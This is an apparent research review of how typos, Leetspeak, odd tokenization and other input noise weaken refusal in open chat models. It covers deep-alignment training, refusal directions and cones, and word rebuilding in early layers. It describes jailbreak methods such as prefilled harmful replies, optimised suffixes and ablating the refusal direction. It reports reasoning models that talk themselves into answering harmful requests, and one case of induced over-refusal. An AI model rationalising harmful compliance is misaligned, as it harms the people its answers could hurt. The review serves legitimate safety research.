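To make alignment deeper, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse from the start, and otherwise it received between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to refuse from there. The researchers also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its other abilities.

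The model then diverged much more from the base model at later positions in the reply, as intended. It also became far less likely to continue a reply that began harmfully.

| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
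| Optimised text added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

General usefulness fell only slightly. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the extra training.

The training helped most when the reply already contained harmful text, which is the situation the model was trained on. It helped less when the attack changed the request, although harmful answers still fell by half or more. Of the attacks tested, those that change the request are the most similar to input noise, but their text is chosen to make the model start its reply by complying. None of the tests used random typos, which are not chosen for that purpose.

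### When a model reasons before it answers

In a model that writes a thinking trace, the first words of the reply may only begin a long deliberation. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied models that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. At the first generated token, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in these models than in ordinary chat models from the same families, though the difference varied greatly between models. Starting the trace with a single safety-related word reduced unsafe answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

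The start of the trace clearly affects whether the model refuses, but doesn't fully determine it. Most replies from these models began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", including replies that ended in refusal, so it would be a mistake to count that first word as compliance.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models can also identify a request as harmful and then generate reasoning that justifies answering it. They tested models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had been further trained on subjects such as mathematics and code. The share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers rose from under 5% before this training to between 60% and 95% after it, even though the trained models still classified 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe when asked.

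The traces show how this can happen. A model might write that a request is illegal, then assume without evidence that the user is a researcher or is writing fiction. Such reasoning accounted for about 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers. To test its effect, Yong and Bach took sentences in which one model, s1.1 7B, justified complying this way, and regenerated them until they no longer did so. The original sentences lowered the model's internal measure of perceived harm and raised its internal measure of compliance, while the replacements barely changed either.

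Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data raised the refusal rate above 95% on the safety tests. About 37% of the resulting safe replies still contained an attempt to justify answering, but the model refused anyway. In these models, refusal can evidently fail or recover well after the first few words.

The requests were in clean text, so this failure can happen without noise or poor comprehension. A model might use a thinking trace to decode a noisy request and notice the harm, but it can also use the trace to explain the harm away.

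### What does a fragile opening predict for noisy requests?

We can separate the two questions with a simple formula. Let $q$ be the probability that a reply opens as a refusal, and let $c$ be the probability that a reply with any other opening turns into one later. If every refusal continues once it has begun, the total refusal rate is

$$P(\text{refusal}) = q + (1-q)c$$

Shallow alignment means that $c$ is small. Suppose $c$ is 0.02 and noise lowers $q$ from 0.95 to 0.60. The refusal rate falls from about 95% to 61%, because the model corrects almost none of the missed refusals. If deeper training raised $c$ to 0.90, the same fall in $q$ would lower the refusal rate only from 99.5% to 96%. The training would prevent most of the loss without changing how noise affects the opening, so its success would not show that noise works by exploiting shallow alignment.

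Correction also helps only when the reply is harmful. When a model answers a garbled harmful request in clean text, its own words may reveal the harm, and a deeply aligned model could stop there. But Bin Safi found that most replies to rewritten requests from ten small and medium-sized models were off-topic. A model giving an off-topic reply has no harmful answer to break off, however deep its alignment.

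Fragile opening words could still help explain why noise prevents refusals, if the choice between refusing and answering was already close. This probably accounts for some of the effect of light typos, since Vega and colleagues found that ordinary random sampling also reversed many borderline refusals. But this explanation seems too weak to account for the effects of heavy rewriting. Howard and colleagues found that even at a temperature of 2, each of their seven models kept at least 84% of the refusals it gave under greedy decoding. Bin Safi also tested two of those models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that Leetspeak removed more than half of their refusals. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different requests and the sampling method excluded very improbable words, but it still suggests that Leetspeak does more than change a few close decisions.

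Studies of language and script suggest that some of the damage to refusal occurs before the reply starts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that three open models had lower internal harm scores for harmful requests in languages with little training data, although the scores still separated harmful from harmless requests. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) argues that romanization can make the harm signal collapse before it reaches the refusal mechanism in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Either change could make a model less likely to open with a refusal, even if safety training had affected every token of the reply.

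Yang and colleagues found a related limit when they trained a single artificial token to restore refusal at the start of a reasoning trace. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the token lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 37.3% to 2.2% for direct harmful requests, but only from 50.8% to 23.2% for reworded ones. They suggest that manipulated prompts often change the model's assessment of harm earlier, and that a better opening can't fully repair this.

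### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have measured how input noise changes the probability that a reply opens with a refusal. Bin Safi measured probabilities at the first position of the reply, but only for the answer letters in a multiple-choice test of meaning. Bin Safi's refusal results came from the finished replies.

The tools for such a study already exist. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the words that usually open a refusal. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) compares them with words that usually open an answer. If $R$ and $C$ are the two sets of opening tokens and $z_t(x)$ is the score the model gives token $t$ after request $x$, the margin in favour of refusal is

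$$G(x) = \log\sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t(x)} - \log\sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t(x)}$$

Suppose refusal openings have a total probability of 90% on a clean request and answer openings have 3%, which gives a margin of about 3.4. If noise changes these to 50% and 40%, the margin falls to 0.2, but a greedy reply may well still begin with a refusal. A small further change, to 40% and 50%, could make the reply begin with an answer instead. The refusal rate would then change only at the second step, although the first step lowered the margin far more.

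On clean text, the first word of the reply can be a good indicator of whether the model will refuse. In *SDialog* (2025), "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests, while the most likely first token after harmless ones, "Here", averaged 0.26. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that "I" opened most refusals by Llama 3.1 8B and almost none of its compliant answers. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested its margin between refusal and compliance on 60 prompts with the same model, and the margin worked about equally well with each of several word lists.

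But "I" can also begin "I can help", so a noise study should measure the probability of longer phrases such as "I cannot" as well as single tokens. However, in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, some rewritten prompts made a fixed refusal sentence far more probable than the original prompts did, yet drew no detected refusal. A noise study would also need a separate list of refusal openings for each model and reply language, since *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 7B typically opens refusals with "I" or "As" in English but "Ich" or "Es" in German.

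An experiment could settle this question by giving a model matched harmful and harmless requests, in clean and noisy forms, and measuring both the refusal margin and how strongly the model represents each request as harmful just before it replies. If noise lowered the margin but left the representation of harm strong, the failure would lie between recognising harm and starting to refuse. If noise weakened both, and restoring the representation also restored the margin, noise would be acting mainly before the reply. The harmless requests would show whether the margin still responded to harm or only to strange text.

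The researchers should then let each reply finish and classify it as a refusal, an on-topic answer or an off-topic reply. Among replies that began to answer the actual request, the share that later turned into refusals would give $c$ for noisy input. For reasoning models, they would need to measure the margin again at the start of the visible answer, because the reasoning trace can shift the decision toward or away from refusal.

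## How much of the failure comes from tokenization?

A fragile opening can explain why a model keeps answering once it starts, but not why noise makes it start. According to the tokenization account, the problem begins before the first layer, when the tokenizer splits a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Experiments on unaltered text confirm that splitting the same text differently affects what a model does. In English, the average effect on strong chat models is fairly small, but nearly all of these experiments measured accuracy rather than refusal.

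### How one typo breaks a word

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a list of merges learned from text. To learn these merges, a program splits a large body of text into bytes, which in English are single characters. It then merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token and repeats this many thousands of times. To encode new text, the tokenizer starts from single bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

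Suppose a tiny tokenizer has learned only six merges. The table applies them to "potatoes" and to a version with two neighbouring letters swapped.

| Merge | "potatoes" | "poattoes" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | p · o · t · a · t · o · e · s | p · o · a · t · t · o · e · s |
| a + t → at | p · o · t · at · o · e · s | p · o · at · t · o · e · s |
| e + s → es | p · o · t · at · o · es | p · o · at · t · o · es |
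| p + o → po | po · t · at · o · es | po · at · t · o · es |
| po + t → pot | pot · at · o · es | No change |
| at + o → ato | pot · ato · es | No change |
| pot + ato → potato | potato · es | No change |

The tokenizer splits the correct spelling into two tokens, one of which is the word "potato", but it splits the typo into five, none of which is related to potatoes. One swap blocks three merges because later merges depend on earlier ones.

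Some typos do less damage. The same tokenizer turns "potatos" into "potato" and "s", which is almost as good as the original. A very common typo may have its own token. *TokSuite* gives the example of "teh", which a tokenizer trained on web pages is more likely to keep whole than one trained on edited text.

Tao and colleagues measured how much corrupting characters or words changes the token sequence in five families of tokenizers. Replacing one character changed about 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. Corrupting a given percentage of characters changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as corrupting the same percentage of words, partly because a text has more characters than words.

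### Same characters, different tokens

Retokenization can show how much of a typo's effect comes from the tokens alone. The tokenizer's normal split is called the canonical tokenization, and models are usually trained only on this split.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution", which might be encoded as a single token, as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or as ten separate letters. Even the tiny tokenizer above could encode "potatoes" in 20 ways. The number of encodings multiplies with each word, so two such words would have 400 and a whole request would have an enormous number.

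Zheng and colleagues tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the input text either at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Finer splits generally did more harm, as the tokenization account predicts. But the size of the effect depended more on the model than on which of the two kinds of split was used. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, random splits lowered Qwen's accuracy from 94.4% to 92.2% and OLMo's from 85.4% to 48.4%.

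The canonical tokenization isn't always the best. The Llama tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

All three models kept more of their performance when they wrote out an answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. Llama kept 90.3% on written answers and 85.6% on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that writing helps because the model's own output has normal tokens, which it can use as context. A refusal usually has to begin within the first few tokens, before the model has produced much of this text. Refusal may therefore be closer to the multiple-choice case, and an average that includes written answers could understate the risk to refusal.

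### Why odd splits resemble misspellings

Models learn to reply sensibly to oddly split text mainly during supervised fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues gave successive versions of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 prompts split into single characters. The base models wrote nearly unreadable text, with words such as "haviin" and "hoome", although some was still relevant to the prompt. The versions with supervised fine-tuning mostly wrote normal English.

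To find out why, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 1B in several ways. The model learned to handle odd splits when its training examples separated the instruction from the reply, even if only with the labels "Question" and "Answer". When the examples joined the two without markers, the share of common English words in the model's output fell from 79% to 7%.

Their explanation is that base and chat models can both read the odd splits but treat them as misspellings. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it imitates the apparent mistakes. A chat model has learned to write a clean reply in a separate turn, even when the user's text is messy.

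Two small tests on Llama 3.1 8B support this. In the first, the base and chat versions repeated an oddly split word correctly more than 90% of the time. In the second, they had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split oddly. They scored 48% and 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

Retokenization is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the part of a typo's effect that comes from tokens. The results also help explain why the ability to answer carries over to noisy text. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to reply fluently to odd token splits it had never seen in training. The results don't establish whether refusal carries over too, because these benchmarks contain ordinary tasks, and a fluent reply to a harmful request could be the wrong one.

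### How early layers rebuild words

Detokenization is the process of putting back together a word that has been split into tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to work from 2022, which proposed that a model's first layers combine a word's tokens into a single representation of its meaning.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama 2 7B internally recombines the pieces of a split word. They randomly split ordinary one-token words into two to five pieces and checked, at each layer, which vocabulary token the model's internal vector at the last piece most resembled. For example, when "cats" was split into "ca" and "ts", they checked whether the vector at "ts" came to resemble the token for "cats".

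At the best layer, it matched the original word more than 80% of the time for the artificial splits, but only about 40% of the time for typos. If a match at any layer counts, the rates rise to 93% and 66%. The two tests used different pieces, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that broken tokens are only part of what makes a typo hard to read. Wrong, missing or swapped letters seem to add a good deal of difficulty.

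A model may recognize a word split one way but not another, even when the number of pieces is the same. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) compared two ways of splitting "advanced" in the same model. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", which looks easier to a person, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of a new word like "draft" or "diet".

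They also located where the model rebuilds words by copying activity from one run of the model into another. The split "po" and "or" produces a good internal version of "poor", while "err" and "or" produces a bad one of "error". Across thousands of such pairs, they copied the output of one early attention layer from the successful run into the failed run. This moved the failed run about 53% of the way towards the successful run's word. Attention carries information from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network then combines it with what is already there.

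This happened in all twelve models tested, within roughly the first 6% to 30% of the layers. In Llama 2 7B, a simple measurement in an early layer scored a random one of the most successful splits above a random one of the least successful 94% to 97% of the time. The method works only for words that have their own token, so it can't show how models rebuild rarer words, such as technical terms.

A model could recover a word internally without using it. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested this by giving three chat models text split into single characters and removing the recovered words from the models' internal vectors. Accuracy dropped sharply when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began in the late layers. Blocking attention between the letters of a word in the early layers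 reduced both recovery and accuracy.

The timing of word recovery seems to matter more than the total, at least in Llama 3.2 3B. That model had recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers, but removing those did most of the damage. Many more became detectable in later layers, where removing them made little difference. On ARC-Easy, Llama recovered 70% of words at its best layer and still lost 36 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B recovered only 54% and lost 2 points, so the recovery score can't be a complete measure of how well a model understands its input.

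If the same holds for refusal, a model could rebuild a dangerous word too late to affect the layers that determine whether it refuses. Yang and colleagues tested only question answering, so this remains a hypothesis.

### How much difference remains inside the model?

If the early layers rebuilt every word perfectly, the later layers would receive the same information whatever the split. Jain, Day and Can measured how far this is from the truth in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*. For a prompt with canonical tokenization 0 and an alternative split μ, they took the vector at the last token of the prompt in each layer ℓ and calculated the displacement

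$$x_\ell^\mu = h_\ell^\mu - h_\ell^0$$

A displacement of zero would mean the split made no difference by that point. Researchers measured the displacement in OLMo 2 7B over the course of pretraining, using a selection of programming prompts. They averaged it over many splits and repeated the measurement with typos for comparison.

The average displacement shrank during pretraining in every plotted layer except the last, where it grew. This held for both odd splits and typos. Pretraining on ordinary text therefore makes the model less sensitive to how a prompt is split, but never removes the difference completely.

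Changes in displacement at the last layer may come from normalization. The vector there differs from the one before it only by this step, which divides the vector by its typical size and then rescales each component. Suppose the canonical vector has length 10 early in training and the displacement is 2, or 20% of it. If the length later falls to 4 and the displacement to 1, the displacement has halved but is now 25% of the vector's length, so it would appear to have grown after normalization. The learned rescaling could have a similar effect.

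So the growth doesn't necessarily mean that the last layer does something new with odd splits. But the model converts the normalized vector into next-token probabilities, so a larger displacement there could still affect the first word of a reply. The measurements used base models and programming prompts, and they can't show whether the displacement points towards answering, towards refusing or in an irrelevant direction.

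### Some languages suffer more

Models probably handle unusual tokenization best in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports tests of three chat models in 27 languages on six kinds of task. Splitting text into tokens at random lowered performance by an average of 23.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% in Qwen3 8B and 9.9% in Gemma 3 12B. Splitting it into single characters lowered performance by 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively.

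Losses tended to be larger in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces. Most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so longer input wasn't the main cause. This suggests that the unfamiliar boundaries cause much of the loss.

Splitting a word into many pieces doesn't always make it unreadable, either. A split seems to hurt a model when it differs from the ones the model learned. Qwen's tokenizer breaks Bengali, Tamil and several other languages almost into single characters even in normal use, and the model learned these languages in that form. Ghosh and Jyothi left them out of the main comparison because their text could hardly be split further.

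### Can training remove the problem?

If unfamiliar splits are the problem, training on more of them should help, even if the tokenizer's vocabulary stays the same. Steger and colleagues tried this with a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters on puzzles about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, random splits reduced the model's accuracy by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on varied splits of the same puzzles made its accuracy almost constant across the levels of splitting they tried, without hurting its performance on normal text.

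Ghosh and Jyothi had less success with a broader task. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions, with up to 30 differently split copies of each. Its accuracy on randomly split questions, averaged over all the languages, rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. But its accuracy on normally split questions also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss from random splits stayed at about 8.6%.

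Training on real character noise can also help. Tao and colleagues trained several language models further on noisy text and measured how far noise shifted their next-token probabilities, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. With one character in ten corrupted, the training reduced the average shift from 0.30 to 0.17.

These results make it harder to separate the tokenization explanation from mismatched generalization. Models with the same vocabulary can be fragile or much more robust depending on their training, so unusual token splits may be another kind of input that safety training doesn't cover. If so, Steger and colleagues' method might restore refusal when the training examples include harmful requests paired with refusals, but their experiments didn't involve safety.

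### What does this mean for refusal?

Refusal can weaken when only the tokens change. According to Ghosh and Jyothi, Geh and colleagues showed in 2025 that splitting harmful English requests into tokens in deliberately chosen ways can bypass safety training. The spelling and meaning stay the same, so the token sequence itself must affect whether a model refuses.

That finding shows that the effect exists, but not how large it usually is. Deliberately selecting a split is like picking the most successful of many noisy copies, and a random split might affect refusal far less. The studies that used random splits measured accuracy rather than refusal. Estimating the usual effect directly would require refusal rates on randomly split harmful requests and on matched harmless ones.

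So far, we can make only a rough comparison, using two models. Splitting English into single characters breaks up words as much as possible, but it lowered Qwen2.5 7B's benchmark performance by only 9% and Llama 3.1 8B's by 21%. In Bin Safi's tests, Leetspeak removed about 72% of Qwen's refusals and 52% of Llama's. That is far more than we would expect from broken tokens alone, unless refusal is much more sensitive to them than other abilities are.

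Tokenization alone also doesn't explain why Qwen lost more of its refusals than the other model, since Qwen copes better with odd splits. Evidence from two models and two different kinds of test isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the changed characters, the safety training or both contribute a great deal.

The original account also predicted that noise would do more harm when it breaks words into more pieces. Vega and colleagues found that scattered edits weaken refusal more than inserted strings do, which fits this prediction. Other findings fit it less well. Tao and colleagues studied models that turn sentences into vectors, and found that changing a word moved the vector about three times as far as changing characters did when both disturbed the tokens equally. Zhang and colleagues tested look-alike letters and styled letters, which both replace familiar tokens with rare ones, yet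 in Llama 3.1 8B one raised refusal of harmful requests and the other lowered it.

Tokenization alone can't explain why noise impairs refusal more than answering, because the model uses the same tokens for both. It can explain how a familiar request becomes an unusual one, but the difference requires a further assumption, such as that the model refuses only when the signal of harm reaches a threshold, and noise weakens the signal slightly, leaving it below that threshold.

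Which word is damaged might matter too. Most words in a request help show what kind of reply the user wants, so a model can lose one and still produce something that looks helpful. But the harm may depend on a single noun. If the tokenizer breaks that noun and the early layers don't rebuild it, the model could keep the form of the request and lose the reason to refuse. This would also produce off-topic replies. No experiment described so far has checked which words the models failed to rebuild.

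### Would byte-level models refuse more reliably?

A byte-level model reads text as the bytes that computers use to store it, with no learned list of word pieces. An English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two, and the styled mathematical letters four. Swapping two letters in "potatoes" changes only two of its eight bytes. A model that reads only bytes also can't encounter an odd split, because each text has just one sequence of bytes.

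Reading characters or bytes instead of tokens does seem to help with some kinds of noise. Tao and colleagues trained four small sentence encoders in the same way, including one that read single characters. With one character in ten corrupted, that encoder kept 70% of its performance, while the others kept 49% to 55%. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) also reports that byte-level language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters are more robust than token-based ones to typos and changes of case or formatting.

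*TokSuite* provides the best-controlled comparison. Its 14 base models, each with about 1 billion parameters, share a design and sources of training text but use different tokenizers. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy on English questions for three of these models.

| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors | Typos, scanning errors and similar noise | Styled Unicode characters |
|---|---|---|---|
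| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 15% | 59% |
| XGLM | 10% | 12% | 11% |

The byte-level model handled spelling errors better, but it had almost no advantage over the Llama tokenizer on typos and similar noise. It also lost about half its accuracy on styled characters. XGLM largely avoided that loss by converting styled characters into ordinary letters before splitting the text, which helped far more than switching to bytes. The differences on spelling are uncertain because the general part of the benchmark has only 40 basic questions in many altered versions.

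Developers have had practical reasons to stay with larger tokens. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that byte-level models consistently train less efficiently and perform worse. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) narrowed this gap by converting existing models, including Olmo 3 7B, to bytes instead of training from scratch. They wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still used word pieces.

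No published test seems to have measured refusal in a byte-level chat model. Bolmo and Olmo 3 would be useful for such a test because they share most of their network. If both had the same safety training, researchers could send them matched harmful and harmless requests and compare how much the harm gap shrinks under noise. If it shrank much less in Bolmo, that would be good evidence that broken tokens cause much of the failure.

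A similar loss would be harder to interpret, because Bolmo still partly relies on word pieces. It groups bytes into patches before the main network processes them, and it adds to each byte the old model's vector for the longest known word piece that ends there. A typo can change both the patches and the vectors. The safety data would also still be mostly clean text, so even a model that read only bytes might not learn to refuse a request written with digits in place of letters.

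## Where inside the model is refusal decided?

The reason noise would impair refusal more than answering depends on which internal signals control refusal and how much of the request's meaning they carry. On clean text, researchers have found one direction in the residual stream that controls refusal in many open chat models, and a partly separate direction that tracks harm.

### A direction found by averaging

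Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared how 13 open chat models process harmful and harmless requests. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the template markers that follow the user's request, where the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun to reply. They averaged the vectors for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. At a given layer and position, this difference of means is

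$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat r$. The projection of a request's vector $x$ onto $\hat r$ is a single number that shows how far $x$ extends in that direction:

$$a(x) = \hat r^\top x$$

Real vectors have thousands of components, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Request | Vector | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
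| Harmful 2 | (4, 7) | 8.0 |
| Harmless 1 | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| Harmless 2 | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

The harmful requests average (5, 6) and the harmless ones (2, 2), so $r$ is (3, 4). Its length is 5, which makes $\hat r$ (0.6, 0.8). The projection of the first harmful request is then 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.6.

So far this is only a measurement, and it changes nothing in the model. To test whether the direction affects refusal, the researchers removed it from every vector by subtracting the projection:

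$$x' = x - (\hat r^\top x)\,\hat r$$

For the second harmful request, this gives (4, 7) − 8.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6). The new projection is zero, and the part of the vector at right angles to $\hat r$ stays the same. In the opposite test, they added $r$ to the vectors of harmless requests. This moves the first harmless request from (1, 3) to (4, 7), which is also the vector of the second harmful request. In a real model, the two requests would still differ in many other dimensions.

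### What removing and adding the direction shows

Without intervention, the 13 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and very few harmless ones. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This suggests that the direction helps cause refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

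Removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 79.9% to 79.8%. Scores on TruthfulQA fell consistently, but that test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

Removing the refusal signal does not always eliminate refusals. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that removal lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The remaining refusals must have come from something else, or from parts of the signal that the averages missed.

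The "refusal direction" gets its name from how changing it affects refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm, danger or something without a simple name. Their averages can't distinguish these possibilities, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Any difference between the two groups can contribute to $r$, whether it lies in the content of the request or in the reply the model is about to give.

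### More than one direction

Averaging also produces only one direction at each layer and position, even if others would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for directions by their effects. They looked for directions that suppress refusal when removed, induce it when added, and otherwise leave replies to harmless requests alone. In the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones:

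$$\mathcal{R} = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The vectors $b_i$ are the edges of the cone. They are at right angles to one another, and any weighted sum of them with no negative weights lies in the cone. If the edges were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone would be the upper right quarter of the plane, and it would contain infinitely many directions, including (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example.

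Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions, though more of the directions inside them worked poorly as dimensions were added. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones. This may be because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 components in the 14-billion-parameter model compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Removing the first component of (3, 5) leaves (0, 5), so the second component is unchanged at that layer. But the next layer now calculates its output from (0, 5), and may write a different second component. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this in Gemma 2 2B, where removing one refusal direction also weakened another at right angles to it in later layers.

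They then required that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed this stricter test, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together suppressed refusal further, which suggests they contribute to refusal in different ways. But the search used the same target replies for every direction, which limits how different the mechanisms could be. Such a search also finds directions that can control refusal, whether or not the model relies on all of them for ordinary requests.

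A study of noise that tracks only the original direction could therefore miss a change in refusal that happens along another one.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model answered or harmless ones that it refused. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They tested chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families on undisguised requests.

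They compared two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last template marker before the reply. The model has read the whole request by either position, but refusal seemed to depend on the markers in between. At each position, they measured whether the mismatched requests were closer to the harmful requests that the model refused or to the harmless ones that it answered.

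| Mismatched request | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

At the end of the request, the vectors mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model responded. A few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

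Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the vectors at the end of the request. Adding this direction to harmless requests made the models refuse them, just as adding the refusal direction did. The researchers therefore needed a test in which the two directions would have different effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

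Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants to make a cake. The model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". The two directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of only around 0.1 (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles).

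The test gives better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. If the harmfulness direction merely pushed the model towards words of refusal, it should have produced "No", so it must have some other effect. The refusal direction's result is harder to interpret because "No" is itself a word of refusal. When adding this direction leaves the cake answer at "No", the model may still classify the request as harmless, or the added direction may make it output "No" however it classifies the request. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, one of the researchers confirmed that "refusal" in this test meant answering "No", and suggested that the refusal direction mainly produces refusal words, whose meaning depends on the context.

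Later evidence that the harmfulness direction has a causal effect on replies is good for Qwen2.5 14B but doubtful for Llama 3.1 8B. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding the direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen. In Llama, it reversed 23% in a first test but none in a more careful test that compared it with random directions of equal strength.

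Evidence from models' weights also suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the weights that matter most for refusing harmful requests, detecting harm, explaining it and writing harmful answers. These four sets of weights barely overlapped in their main models, Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. With the weights for harmful answers disabled, the models could still largely detect and explain harm, although they often refused to do so until the researchers started the reply for them. Refusal depended on a short run of consecutive layers, while the ability to write harmful answers was spread more widely.

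### How much of what the model knows does refusal use?

A model could detect that a request is harmful without using everything it represents about right and wrong. In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal uses that broader moral content or only a narrow signal of harm. The main experiment used OLMo 3 7B.

Moral content appeared early in OLMo's training. A set of three directions, based on stories, fables and everyday moral judgments, had nearly reached its final form by the end of pretraining. It rotated once during post-training, by about 40 degrees, and did not change again. Post-training must have built most of the refusal direction, however, because the corresponding direction in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to it. This fits the mismatched generalization hypothesis.

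In the finished model, the refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to the moral directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06. By itself, this is weak evidence that refusal ignores moral content, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The position also matters, because at the marker between the prompt and the reply, the vectors vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions in the four models studied. In OLMo, even genuine moral directions did not stand out from chance there.

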